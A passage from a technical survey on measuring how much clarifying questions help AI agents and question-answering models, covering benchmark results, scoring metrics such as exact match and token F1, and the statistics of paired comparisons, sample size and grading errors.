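This is the share of right questions that the agent put to use. Tao and colleagues don't publish the ratio, but it follows from their figures. The table shows results for seven of the 11 models when the prompt contained no hint that the task might be ambiguous.

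| Model | Final accuracy | Questions per task | CE-A | CE-B | CE-B / CE-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 43.1% | 0.84 | 93.8% | 89.2% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 0.81 | 87.8% | 82.2% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.8% | 0.58 | 92.0% | 88.3% | 96% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 29.4% | 0.54 | 90.1% | 83.8% | 93% |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 24.2% | 0.60 | 91.1% | 75.0% | 82% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 0.61 | 78.6% | 60.7% | 77% |
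| Qwen3.6-Max | 12.3% | 0.07 | 94.7% | 89.5% | 95% |

Kimi and MiMo asked the right question almost equally often, but Kimi then passed the checkpoint 93% of the time and MiMo 82%. This difference arose after the user had answered, though CE-B alone might suggest that MiMo asks worse questions. The ratio slightly overstates how well all the models use answers, since an agent may pass a checkpoint that it would have passed without asking. Qwen's ratio means little because it asked only about 15 questions in the whole test.

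The leading models' larger problem was that they seldom asked questions. The tasks have 2.2 ambiguities on average, and even Doubao asked fewer than one question per task, though an agent that fails early never reaches the later ambiguities. A prompt that warned of possible ambiguity raised average accuracy over ten models from 28.6% to 33.7%. With this prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as many questions and passed more checkpoints, but its final accuracy fell from 39.8% to 38.9%, a difference of two tasks.

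Tao and colleagues also compared results at 146 ambiguous checkpoints that nine of the models all reached. Agents that searched and then asked passed 93.4% of the time. Those that guessed after at most three searches passed 56.5% of the time, and those that guessed after more searches passed 51.9%. The researchers conclude that continuing to search instead of asking is a major cause of failure. The advantage of asking is so large that it is probably real, but the agents chose when to ask. Those that searched longer may have done slightly worse only because they searched longer at the harder checkpoints.

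Gemini's accuracy was 40.8% on the original tasks and 81.0% on versions without the ambiguity. The 40.8% already includes whatever Gemini gained from the questions it chose to ask. Measuring that gain would require another run in which the agent could search but not ask.

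## Question answering: correct answers after clarification

Factual questions usually have short answers, which are easy to score unless a question has several right answers. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives the example "Who won the US open?" For tennis in 2023, the right answer is Novak Djokovic if the user meant the men's singles and Coco Gauff if the user meant the women's. A system that first asks "Which event?" can give each user the right name.

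To measure how much that clarifying question helps, the experimenter fixes the user's intended reading, say the women's singles, and hides it from the solver. The solver answers once from the original question alone and once after asking the clarifying question of a simulated user, who replies according to that reading. In this example, an answer counts as correct only if it names Gauff.

### One reading per user

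Scoring answers after clarification requires questions whose possible readings have already been listed. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, examined 14,042 questions from NQ-Open, a collection of real Google queries, and found more than half of them ambiguous. They wrote a precise version of the question for each plausible answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CondAmbigQA*, instead state the condition under which each answer is correct. For example, the answer to "Who was the king of England in 1688?" is James II before the Glorious Revolution and William III after it. GPT-4o drafted the conditions and answers from 20 Wikipedia passages per question, and annotators corrected them. These references still need checking, since William didn't take the crown until February 1689 by the modern calendar.

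It may seem generous to accept any answer on the list, but then asking can't help. Suppose half the users mean the men's singles and half the women's, and the solver knows both winners but assumes the men's event unless told otherwise:

| What counts as correct (invented figures) | Answering at once | Answering after the reply |
|---|---|---|
| The winner of the event this user meant | 50% | 100% |
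| The winner of either event | 100% | 100% |

Under the second rule, the user's reply doesn't change which names count as correct, so the solver does best by giving the answer it is surest of. The rule could even make asking look harmful. A solver that knew only the men's winner would score 100% by answering at once, but after asking, it would probably give a wrong name to every user who replied "women's singles".

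The experimenter also has to decide how often each reading occurs. Zhang and Choi tried two ways on AmbigQA's ambiguous questions, weighting all readings equally or using the readings that the original annotators had answered. They supplied the clarifying questions and replies ready-made, written by GPT-3.5 with all the readings in view. The figures are the percentage of outputs that contained the intended answer:

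| Model | Readings | Question alone | With question and reply | Precise question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Equal weight | 22.7 | 40.8 | 41.2 |
| GPT-3 | As annotators read them | 51.8 | 61.8 | 62.0 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Equal weight | 18.1 | 32.0 | 26.5 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | As annotators read them | 37.3 | 47.9 | 42.0 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | Equal weight | 17.9 | 33.5 | 28.5 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | As annotators read them | 40.0 | 50.9 | 45.2 |

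GPT-3's gain falls from 18.1 points with equal weighting to 10.0 with the annotators' readings, because its answers without clarification already match the usual reading much of the time. Equal weighting therefore overstates how much asking helps typical users, but it better shows the effect on users who intend an unusual reading.

The last column is the full condition, but both Llama models did better with the clarifying question and reply than with the precise question. Zhang and Choi think the precise questions read unnaturally because annotators changed as few words as possible. For Llama 2 7B Chat with the annotators' readings, gap recovered would be 10.6 / 4.7, or 226%, so the full condition isn't an upper bound on this data. GPT-3 still fails on 38% of the precise questions, probably in many cases because it lacks the fact, which no clarifying question can supply.

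### Exact match and token-overlap F1

**Exact match** gives 1 if the answer is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise, after the scorer has removed capital letters, punctuation and articles. **Token-overlap F1** gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision and recall by the same formula as ASK-F1, but here they count words:

precision = shared words / words in the answer

recall = shared words / words in the reference

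Suppose the user meant the king before the Revolution, so the reference is "James II":

| System's answer | Correct? | Exact match | Token F1 | Contains the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James II | Yes | 1 | 1.00 | Yes |
| James II was king until December | Yes | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |
| James I | No | 0 | 0.50 | No |
| James II or William III | Undecided | 0 | 0.57 | Yes |

Exact match marks the correct sentence in the second row wrong, and token F1 gives it 0.50, the same score as an answer that names the wrong king. Either metric can distort the clarification gain if asking changes the style of the answer. A solver that answers in two words without a conversation but in full sentences after one would seem to get worse.

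Zhang and Choi avoid the problem with full sentences by checking only whether the output contains the reference answer. This is sensible for chat models, but it also marks the last row correct, where the solver hasn't chosen a reading. When one reading has several acceptable wordings, such as "Coco Gauff" and "Cori Gauff", the scorer can compare the output with each and keep the best match, provided the list doesn't include answers to other readings.

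### Labelling a question by the answers it leads to

Once a final answer has a score, that score can also be used to train the asker. Chat models usually learn from people's choices between two possible next replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this discourages asking, since a complete answer looks better than a question even if it rests on a guess. They therefore continue the conversation before judging. For a query with *k* expected answers, they simulate *k* users, one for each answer. Each user replies to the candidate question, a model answers, and the question's score is the share of users who get their expected answer:

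score(*q*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ EM(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the answer user *i* expects, ŷᵢ is the answer that user gets, and EM is exact match.

Four users might ask who won the US Open and each mean a different event: men's singles, women's singles, men's doubles or women's doubles. If the model asks "Which event?" and then gives three of them the right answer, the question scores 0.75. If it asks "Do you mean tennis or golf?", all four reply "tennis". The model then answers "Djokovic", which is right for one of the four, so the question scores 0.25. Answering "Djokovic" without asking also scores 0.25, and the researchers break such ties in favour of the direct answer.

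For each query, they compared six candidate clarifying questions and trained the asker to prefer the higher-scoring ones. The test used 1,960 AmbigQA questions, of which 1,172 are ambiguous, with 3.7 answers on average. GPT-4 played the users. A user's final answer counted as wrong if GPT-4 judged that the clarifying question didn't address the ambiguity, or if GPT-4's reply contained the expected answer. Askers built on the same base model shared an answering model, so differences between them come from the questions they asked.

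The measure is again called F1, but it compares sets of answers instead of words. Precision is the share of the system's answers that are right, and recall is the share of expected answers that the system found. When the system asks a clarifying question, an answer counts only if it is right for the user who replied.

| System | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
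| Asks, trained only on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asks, questions ranked by a model that reads them | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Asks, questions ranked by the answers they led to | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Ranking by outcome scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than ranking by reading. The comparison with the first row is harder to interpret, because a system that gives one answer can't find every expected answer when there are several. But that system's score barely changed when the researchers let it give as many answers as were expected.

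A more serious doubt comes from the 788 questions with only one expected answer. Asking should hardly matter when there is no second reading to rule out, yet Llama 2's score on these questions rose from 25.4 to 38.3, a larger rise than on the ambiguous questions (16.8 to 28.2). Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that clarifying questions can help a model recall correct answers in general. A simpler explanation is that the simulated user may have given hints, because it had seen the expected answer, even though it couldn't state it. A real user wouldn't have that information. Hints might also explain part of the lead over the other askers, since training rewarded any question that drew out a useful reply. It would be safer to give the simulated user only the precise question.

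The researchers also trained a model that could either ask for clarification or answer directly. With Llama 2, it asked for clarification on about 56% of the questions and scored 24.3, against 32.8 for the system that always asked. Asking less often explains only part of that gap. Sending a random 56% of questions to the always-asking system and the rest to the direct-answer model would score roughly 0.56 × 32.8 + 0.44 × 21.1 = 27.7. The combined model was probably worse at asking, answering or both. Choosing when to ask raised its score by about a point, since the same model scored 23.4 when it asked equally often but at random.

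### Spending a limited number of questions

*Clarify When Necessary* treats the choice of when to ask as a separate problem. A system may ask about only a fixed share of its queries, say 10%, and has to pick those where asking will help most. Uncertainty about the answer is an imperfect guide, since a model may be unsure only because it doesn't know the fact.

Zhang and Choi's method, INTENT-SIM, estimates uncertainty about the user's meaning instead:

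1. The model writes a clarifying question.
2. It plays the user and samples ten replies.
3. A second model groups replies that mean the same thing.
4. The method computes the entropy of the groups, and the system asks about the queries with the highest entropy.

When asked "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the model asked whether the user meant awards won or nominations. In the researchers' illustration, the simulated replies were 80% awards won and 20% nominations, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split.

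The results below are from the 2023 version of Zhang and Choi's paper, which reports each budget's gain as a percentage of the gain from clarifying every query. Choosing queries at random would achieve 10%, 20% and 30% on average.

| Queries clarified | GPT-3 | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 13B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 6% | 11% |
| 20% | 29% | 19% | 17% |
| 30% | 49% | 26% | 37% |

The method clearly beat chance with GPT-3, had mixed results with the 13B model, and fell below chance at every budget with the 7B model. Even GPT-3's best result was a small gain. Based on the published accuracies, clarifying every query would have added a little under 5 points, so achieving 49% of that instead of 30% is worth about 0.9 points. The simpler approach of measuring entropy over the model's answers did equally well with GPT-3 and better with the 7B model.

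According to the 2023 abstract, the system also doubled the gain from random selection at a budget of 10%. INTENT-SIM did so in one of the six combinations of task and model, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The 2025 abstract omits this claim.

A likely weakness of INTENT-SIM is that it does not test whether the solver could use the reply. If the model can't correctly answer either how many Grammys Houston won or how many times she was nominated, asking which one the user means won't produce a correct answer, even if the replies are evenly split.

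### Asking when the gain exceeds the cost

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* presents a method, REVOIR, that estimates the quality of the final answer before it decides whether to ask. Write G(*b*) for the expected score of the answer the system would give under its present belief *b* about the user's meaning, *b*′ for its belief after the reply, and C for the cost to the user of reading or writing a message. If the conversation ends with the system's answer, then

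V(answer now) = G(*b*) − C(answer)

V(ask) = E[G(*b*′) − C(answer) − C(question) − C(reply)]

and the system asks only if V(ask) is larger. With invented numbers, suppose the expected score is 0.50 now and 0.62 after a reply, and only the question and reply have a cost. If they cost 0.05 together, asking is worth 0.57 and the system should ask. If they cost 0.15, asking is worth 0.47 and it should answer.

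A language model supplies all the estimates. It lists five possible meanings, rates how well each fits the conversation, and proposes five questions. For each question, it simulates one reply per meaning, writes the answer it would then give, and grades that answer. Each message has a length penalty, which is zero up to a word budget and then rises steadily to 1 at twice the budget. At the smallest setting tested, a question of up to 100 words and a reply of up to 50 have no penalty, however many came before them. The formula therefore penalizes long messages but not repeated interruptions, which many users would mind more.

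The test used the later, 2,000-question release of CondAmbigQA, with 380 combinations of question and reading held out. GPT-4o-mini graded each final answer from 0 to 1 against the reference for the intended reading. These are the results with Llama 3.1 8B when the first answer ended the conversation:

| Method | Questions per case | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0 | 0.495 |
| Asks until its uncertainty is low enough | 3.86 | 0.522 |
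| Information gain minus cost, smallest budget | 1.96 | 0.526 |
| REVOIR, smallest budget | 1.94 | 0.537 |
| Model decides for itself (ReAct) | 3.80 | 0.541 |
| REVOIR, largest budget | 5.57 | 0.553 |
| ReAct, majority vote of 20 samples | 5.63 | 0.564 |
| Model sees the reference answer | 0 | 0.619 |

REVOIR's clearest advantage here is that it needs fewer questions. It came within 0.004 of the score of ReAct, a standard way of having a model reason and then act, while asking about half as many questions. When the two asked a similar number, 3.95 against 3.80, they scored almost the same. Aiming for better answers instead of lower uncertainty raised the score by 0.011 at the smallest budget, which is modest evidence for the theory. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B and with GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR gave better answers than every version of ReAct.

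When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR at the smallest budget asked 1.00 question per case instead of 1.94, and its correctness rose to 0.564. Giving an answer could now also reveal what the user meant. The other methods asked more questions than they did without corrections.

In the last row of the table, a model that had seen the right answer and restated it in its own words scored only 0.619, while the reference text itself scored 0.995. The grader evidently marks down many answers that should be correct, much as exact match does, which leaves little room for clarifying questions to raise the score. When human annotators preferred one of two answers, they agreed with the grader's ranking in 41 of 57 pairs.

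When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used more than minimal reasoning, answering at once scored higher than any of the interactive methods. Asked "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", it listed actors from the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and three television versions. The grader didn't penalise extra answers, so a list that covered every reading scored well whichever one the user meant. This has much the same effect as the any-answer rule. To measure clarification, an experiment has to require a single answer or deduct points for extra ones. But a user might prefer a short list to being asked a question, so listing answers is worth including as a comparison method.

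### Averaging only over the cases where the system asked

Some researchers also report the average score over only those cases in which the system asked something. It looks like a direct measure of the questions, but each system chooses its own cases. Take 50 clear questions, which a solver gets right 90% of the time whether it asks or not, and 50 ambiguous ones, which it gets right 20% of the time without asking and 60% with. Two systems use this solver and ask equally good questions:

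| System (invented figures) | Asks about | Correct where it asked | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 ambiguous | 60% | 75% |
| B | 40 clear, 10 ambiguous | 84% | 59% |

B looks far better in the third column because it mostly asks when there is nothing to clarify. The ranking of published systems can also depend on which cases are counted. Li and colleagues train their system, CIGAsk, on how much each reply raises the probability of the right answer. They report an overall score of 0.673 for their 3B model and 0.681 for an earlier method, ACT. Over the cases where each system asked, CIGAsk leads by 0.633 to 0.620. The two systems' results also come from different base models and test procedures, so neither comparison settles which is better. To compare the questions themselves, the experimenter can make both systems ask about the same fixed set of queries, with the same user and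 the same solver.

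## Telling a real gain from noise

Two askers can face the same queries, user and solver and still get different scores by chance. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks, because a benchmark contains only a few hundred of the many requests people might make, and another few hundred would be slightly easier or harder. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this data noise and separates it from prediction noise, which arises because a model answers the same question differently each time. A clarification experiment has prediction noise in three places. The asker may write a different question, the simulated user may word its reply differently, and the solver may write a different program from the same reply. The metric can also make mistakes, for example by failing a correct program.

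Adding tasks reduces both kinds of noise Wang describes, while rerunning the same tasks reduces only prediction noise. Neither method corrects a consistent error in the metric.

### The standard error of a gain

If a system solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The simplest way to compare two scores treats them as if they came from separate sets of tasks:

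SE(p₂ − p₁) = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

In about 95% of experiments, the measured difference lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. Researchers therefore usually call a difference statistically significant only if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors.

The CLARITI study compared several askers on 250 software issues, but its results tables give no standard errors. The standard errors below are unpaired estimates calculated from the published percentages.

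| Comparison | Issues solved | Difference | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions → CLARITI's questions | 56 → 92 | 14.4 points | 4.0 points | 3.6 |
| GPT-5's questions → CLARITI's questions | 89 → 92 | 1.2 points | 4.3 points | 0.3 |
| CLARITI without its reward for relevance → complete CLARITI | 80 → 92 | 4.8 points | 4.2 points | 1.1 |

The first row is good evidence that asking helped, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.5 to 22.3 points. The difference in the second row is three issues. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that their small model matches GPT-5, and it may, but the interval runs from about 7 points worse to nearly 10 points better. The drop from 36.8% to 32.0% could easily be due to chance, though they take it as confirmation that the reward for relevance matters.

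Percentages calculated from several scores are even less certain, because chance errors in each score affect the result. CLARITI recovered 75% of the gap, a figure that depends on the hidden, clarified and full scores. By the same unpaired method, its standard error is about 20 percentage points.

### Counting only the tasks that changed

These estimates are probably too cautious, because every asker in the study worked on the same 250 issues. A very hard issue fails whoever asks the questions, and an easy one passes. Such issues raise or lower both scores together, so their effect cancels when the experimenter subtracts. If A and B are the outcomes of one task in the two conditions, each 1 or 0, then

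Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the two conditions tend to succeed on the same tasks, and a larger covariance makes the difference less noisy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls this noise reduction "free" and recommends using it whenever two systems answer the same questions.

For results that are either a pass or a fail, the usual paired test is McNemar's. Like the Wilcoxon test in Ambig-SWE, it ignores tasks whose outcome stayed the same. Let *g* be the number of tasks gained (a fail became a pass) and *l* the number lost (a pass became a fail). Then

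gain = (g − l) / n

SE ≈ √(g + l) / n

If the questions made no difference, each task whose outcome changed would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with 20 tasks, of which 8 are gained, 1 is lost and 11 stay the same. Nine coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 8 to 1 only 3.9% of the time, so the result is significant even with so few tasks.

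The same net gain can be strong or weak evidence. If 12 issues are gained and none lost, the net gain is 12/√12 = 3.5 standard errors. If 60 are gained and 48 lost, the net gain is still 12, but that is only 12/√108 = 1.2 standard errors. This is why *g* and *l* are worth publishing with the raw scores.

CLARITI's 12-issue advantage from the relevance reward would be significant if no more than about 37 issues changed outcome. The unpaired estimate in effect assumes that about 113 did. Wang found that on many benchmarks the paired standard error of a difference is close to the ordinary standard error of one score. Here that would be about 3 points, equivalent to 58 issues changing outcome, and the advantage would be 1.6 standard errors. But Wang compared different models. When one solver receives different questions and answers, fewer issues may change outcome, so the issue-by-issue results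 are needed to determine whether the advantage is significant.

McNemar's test assumes that the tasks are independent, which is often untrue in clarification benchmarks. Qulac's 762 facets come from only 198 queries, and LHAW makes several variants of the same original task. If a search engine handles one query badly, it may fail on all of that query's facets. Calculating the standard error from whole groups of related tasks corrects for this. Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but raised it by only 10% on another reading test.

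Comparing many askers also makes false differences more likely. Seven askers make 21 pairs, so if all seven were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about one false difference on average. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for every pair tested, including those a researcher might leave out of the paper.

### How many tasks a small gain needs

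An experimenter can work out beforehand whether a benchmark is large enough. Power is the probability that a test detects a gain that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard sample-size formula for paired results. If a share ψ of the tasks changes outcome and the true gain is δ, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ψ − δ²) / δ²

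The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, in standard errors. A true gain of exactly that size has only a 50% chance of passing, because the measured gain is as likely to be too low as too high. The additional 0.84 raises that chance to 80%.

If the experimenter wants to detect a gain of 2 points and expects 15% of tasks to change outcome, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1496 / 0.0004, or about 2,900 tasks. About 435 of these would change outcome, and the net gain would be 58 tasks. The standard error of the net gain is √435, or about 21 tasks, so the gain is roughly the required 2.8 standard errors. With separate tasks in each condition and success rates near 36%, the experimenter would need about 9,000 tasks per condition.

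The next table uses the same approximation to show the smallest gain that a benchmark can detect with 80% power.

| Tasks | 5% change outcome | 15% change outcome | 30% change outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4.0 points | 6.9 points | 9.7 points |
| 500 | 2.8 points | 4.9 points | 6.9 points |
| 1,000 | 2.0 points | 3.4 points | 4.9 points |
| 2,900 | 1.2 points | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |

Most coding benchmarks for clarification have 250 to 500 tasks. That is enough to show that asking helps when it adds 10 or 15 points, but usually too few to rank two good askers. Detecting CONTRA's 0.6-point lead in pass@1 would take more than 30,000 tasks if 15% of tasks had different outcomes under the two methods being compared.

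The smallest gain a comparison can reliably detect depends as much on the share of tasks whose outcome changes as on the number of tasks. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) describes a comparison in which 35 of 200 answers changed, so it could reliably detect only a gain of 8.3 points or more. Other comparisons on the same 200 questions changed 2.5% to 7.5% of the answers and could detect smaller gains. A pilot run on some of the tasks gives a rough estimate of the share that will change.

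Ordinary calculators can easily lead to the wrong sample size. Some return the number of tasks per condition for an unpaired test, which a user may then multiply by one minus the correlation between the two conditions. Kotawala shows that for scores of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, this gives 515 tasks, about half of the 1,028 needed.

### Running the same tasks again

Writing thousands of new tasks takes a lot of work, so an experimenter may prefer to repeat the existing ones. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much repeated runs differ. They ran three models in two agent programs on all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was typically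 about 1.5 points. The difference between two runs of the same agent therefore has a standard deviation of about √2 × 1.5 = 2.1 points.

They calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. The calculation is for a fixed set of 500 issues, so nine runs can show that one agent is better on those issues, but not whether it would also be better on 500 others.

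Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the variation, because small differences in the computation remain. Two runs at temperature zero on an issue in Django, a Python web framework, were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one run searched a single file and failed to fix the issue, while the other searched a whole directory and fixed it.

A lower temperature can also change the effect the experimenter wants to measure. One agent in the study resolved 31.4% of the issues at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. In the A + B example, where 80% of users want (A+B)², the solver guesses this reading in 80% of runs, and the expected gain from asking is 22 points. If a lower temperature made it guess (A+B)² every time, it would be right for 80% of users without asking, and the gain would fall to 10 points, assuming that success after an answer stayed at 90%. Miller advises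 against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise and recommends averaging several runs instead.

In a clarification experiment, it matters which part gets repeated. Suppose the experimenter holds *D* separate conversations about each task and runs the solver *S* times after each one. The squared standard error of the clarified score is then

SE² = ( ω² + τ²/D + σ²/(D × S) ) / n

where ω² is the variance between tasks, τ² the variance between conversations about the same task, and σ² the variance between solver runs after the same conversation. Ten solver runs after a single conversation reduce only the last term. If the asker happened to write a poor question that time, all ten runs start from the same poor question, so it is better to repeat the whole conversation.

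More runs eventually stop helping, because repeating the tasks does not reduce ω². In an invented example with 198 questions, Miller shows that going from one run per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of runs would lower it only to 6.6. Wang found that prediction noise is usually the larger part of the noise in paired comparisons, so repeated runs should usually help. In one comparison on SWE-bench Verified, averaging each model's results over five consecutive training checkpoints increased the difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

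The experimenter has to average the runs of each task before calculating the standard error. Treating ten runs of 250 tasks as 2,500 independent tasks makes the result look more certain than it is.

### Giving partial credit

Another way to get more information from each task is to give partial credit, such as the share of checkpoints an agent reached. A score between 0 and 1 with an average of *m* has a variance of at most *m*(1 − *m*), and reaches that maximum only when every score is 0 or 1. Partial credit therefore usually makes the scores less noisy.

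Partial credit can also make the gain smaller. If a missing detail affects only one of ten checkpoints, supplying it may turn a fail into a pass, a gain of 1, while the partial score rises by only 0.1. Partial credit makes the gain easier to detect only if the noise shrinks proportionally more than the gain does. It may also reward work unrelated to the question. And a program that does nine tenths of the job may be useless to the person who asked for it.

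Partial scores can also vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in its first run and 0.10 in its third. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied a single task in which agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. The score measures how well the program ranks late flights above punctual ones. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. When they compared only three runs of each, the weaker combination came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the agents apart would take about 39 to 113 runs of each. A continuous score therefore does not guarantee a precise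 result, although a benchmark with many tasks would average out some of this variation.

### When the metric makes mistakes

Software tests can be wrong as well. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the source of the issues in Ambig-SWE and the CLARITI study. At least six experienced engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of those problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. Of the problems reviewed, 35.5% had tests that required one way of writing the program, and another 18.8% had tests that checked for features the description didn't mention.

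For example, the tests for one issue import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so many correct programs fail. This is the problem of lost function names again, but here the name was missing from the original issue. About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, are faulty. The true share may be higher, because the audit covered only problems that o3 often failed.

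OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it as well. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the total. Software engineers, five to each task, counted 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

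Some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, so incomplete programs can pass. Only about 70% of the benchmark's tasks are sound, but the best published score is 80.3%, so models must be passing some of the broken ones.

Both kinds of error can hide a clarification gain. If the tests require a name that even the full request lacks, a simulated user who has only that request can't supply it, and the program is likely to fail with or without questions. If the tests check too little, a program that ignores the missing detail may pass in the hidden condition, so the answer can't improve the result. LHAW and HiL-Bench, which both use SWE-bench Pro, kept only tasks that reference models could pass with the full information, which removes impossible tasks but not tasks whose tests are too lenient.

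Search and question answering have similar problems. Assessors can't read every page in a large collection, so they usually judge only the pages that earlier search engines ranked highly, and the scorer counts the rest as irrelevant. A user's answer may lead the search engine to a relevant page that nobody has judged, which makes the measured gain too small. In question answering, both exact match and model graders reject some correct answers worded differently from the reference.

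The effect of random grading errors is easy to calculate. Suppose the metric fails a share *a* of correct outputs and passes a share *b* of incorrect ones. If the true success rate is *p*, then

measured success = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b = b + (1 − a − b)p

The *b* at the start is the same in both conditions, so it disappears when the experimenter subtracts one from the other:

measured gain = (1 − a − b) × true gain

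With *a* = 10% and *b* = 5%, a true gain of 20 points shrinks to 17. If the share of tasks that change outcome stays about the same, detecting the smaller gain takes 1.38 times as many tasks (1 / 0.85²). Tasks whose result never changes also shrink the measured gain. If 30% of tasks failed whatever the solver did, a 20-point gain on the others would appear as 14 points overall.

Gap recovered has the advantage that these errors don't change it, because they shrink the gain and the gap by the same factor. Suppose the true hidden, clarified and full scores are 20%, 40% and 60%. With the same error rates, the measured scores are 22%, 39% and 56%. The gap recovered is 50% either way (20/40 and 17/34), while the share of the full score rises from 67% to 70%.

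None of this holds if the metric makes more mistakes in one condition than in the other. Suppose a solver gives longer answers after a conversation, and the metric therefore marks 20% of correct outputs wrong in the clarified condition but still 10% in the hidden one. The measured gain falls from 17 points to 13, and running more tasks will make that estimate more precise without correcting the error. To find such errors, someone can grade a sample from both conditions by hand, without knowing which condition each output came from, and compare the results with the metric's.

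## Separating the question from the use of its answer

A gain in task success doesn't show what produced it, even when the gain is clearly larger than the noise. A clarifying question raises success only if it asks about something that matters, the reply contains the information, and the solver acts on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a solver always fails without a missing detail. In one system, the asker requests the detail in 90% of tasks, the user supplies it 90% of the time when asked, and the solver then succeeds half the time, so overall success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 40.5%. In another, the asker requests the detail in only 50% of tasks, the user again supplies it 90% of the time, and the solver then succeeds 90% of the time. Overall success is still 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 40.5%, although the first system needs a better solver and the second needs a better asker.

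In some of the earlier results, models failed at the last step, using the answer. Qwen 3 Coder searched for files whose locations the user had just given it, and on DiscoBench some models asked the right question and still failed the checkpoint.

### Crossing askers with solvers

The simplest remedy is to keep the solver and the simulated user fixed and change only the asker. Any difference in success, apart from noise, must then come from the questions and the replies they drew out. But the result holds only for that solver, and another might make more of the same answers or less. To find out, an experimenter can run every asker with every solver:

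| Solver (invented success rates) | Asker A | Asker B | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 34% | 4 points |
| Strong | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| Strong − weak | 20 points | 28 points | |

Three numbers summarise the table:

asker effect = (4 + 12) / 2 = 8 points

solver effect = (20 + 28) / 2 = 24 points

interaction = 12 − 4 = 8 points

The asker effect is the average advantage of B over A, and the solver effect is the average advantage of the strong solver over the weak one. The interaction is the amount by which B's advantage grows when the strong solver replaces the weak one, though some textbooks halve it. If one team published 30% for the weak solver with asker A, and another published 62% for the strong solver with asker B, 24 points of the 32-point difference would come from the solver and 8 from the asker, but readers might credit the better questions with much of the difference.

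A positive interaction like this one suggests that using B's answers takes skill. The interaction can also be negative, for instance when the strong solver guesses most of the missing details and so learns little from either asker. If the interaction is large enough to reverse the askers' ranking, which asker is better depends on the solver.

The table should also have a column for success without questions. If the weak solver scored 33% on its own, asker A would be lowering its success, and comparing A with B wouldn't show this.

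Measuring the interaction as precisely as the asker effect above would take four times as many tasks. With 250 tasks and the unpaired formula, the standard error is about 3 points for the asker effect and about 6 for the interaction, because the asker effect is the average of the two differences and the interaction is one difference minus the other. An 8-point result would therefore be significant for the asker effect but not for the interaction.

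If the asker asks all its questions before the work begins, the experimenter can save each conversation and give the same text to every solver. The solvers then differ only in what they do with it. This isn't possible when questions come up during the work, because those questions depend on what the solver has done so far.

### One asker, five agents

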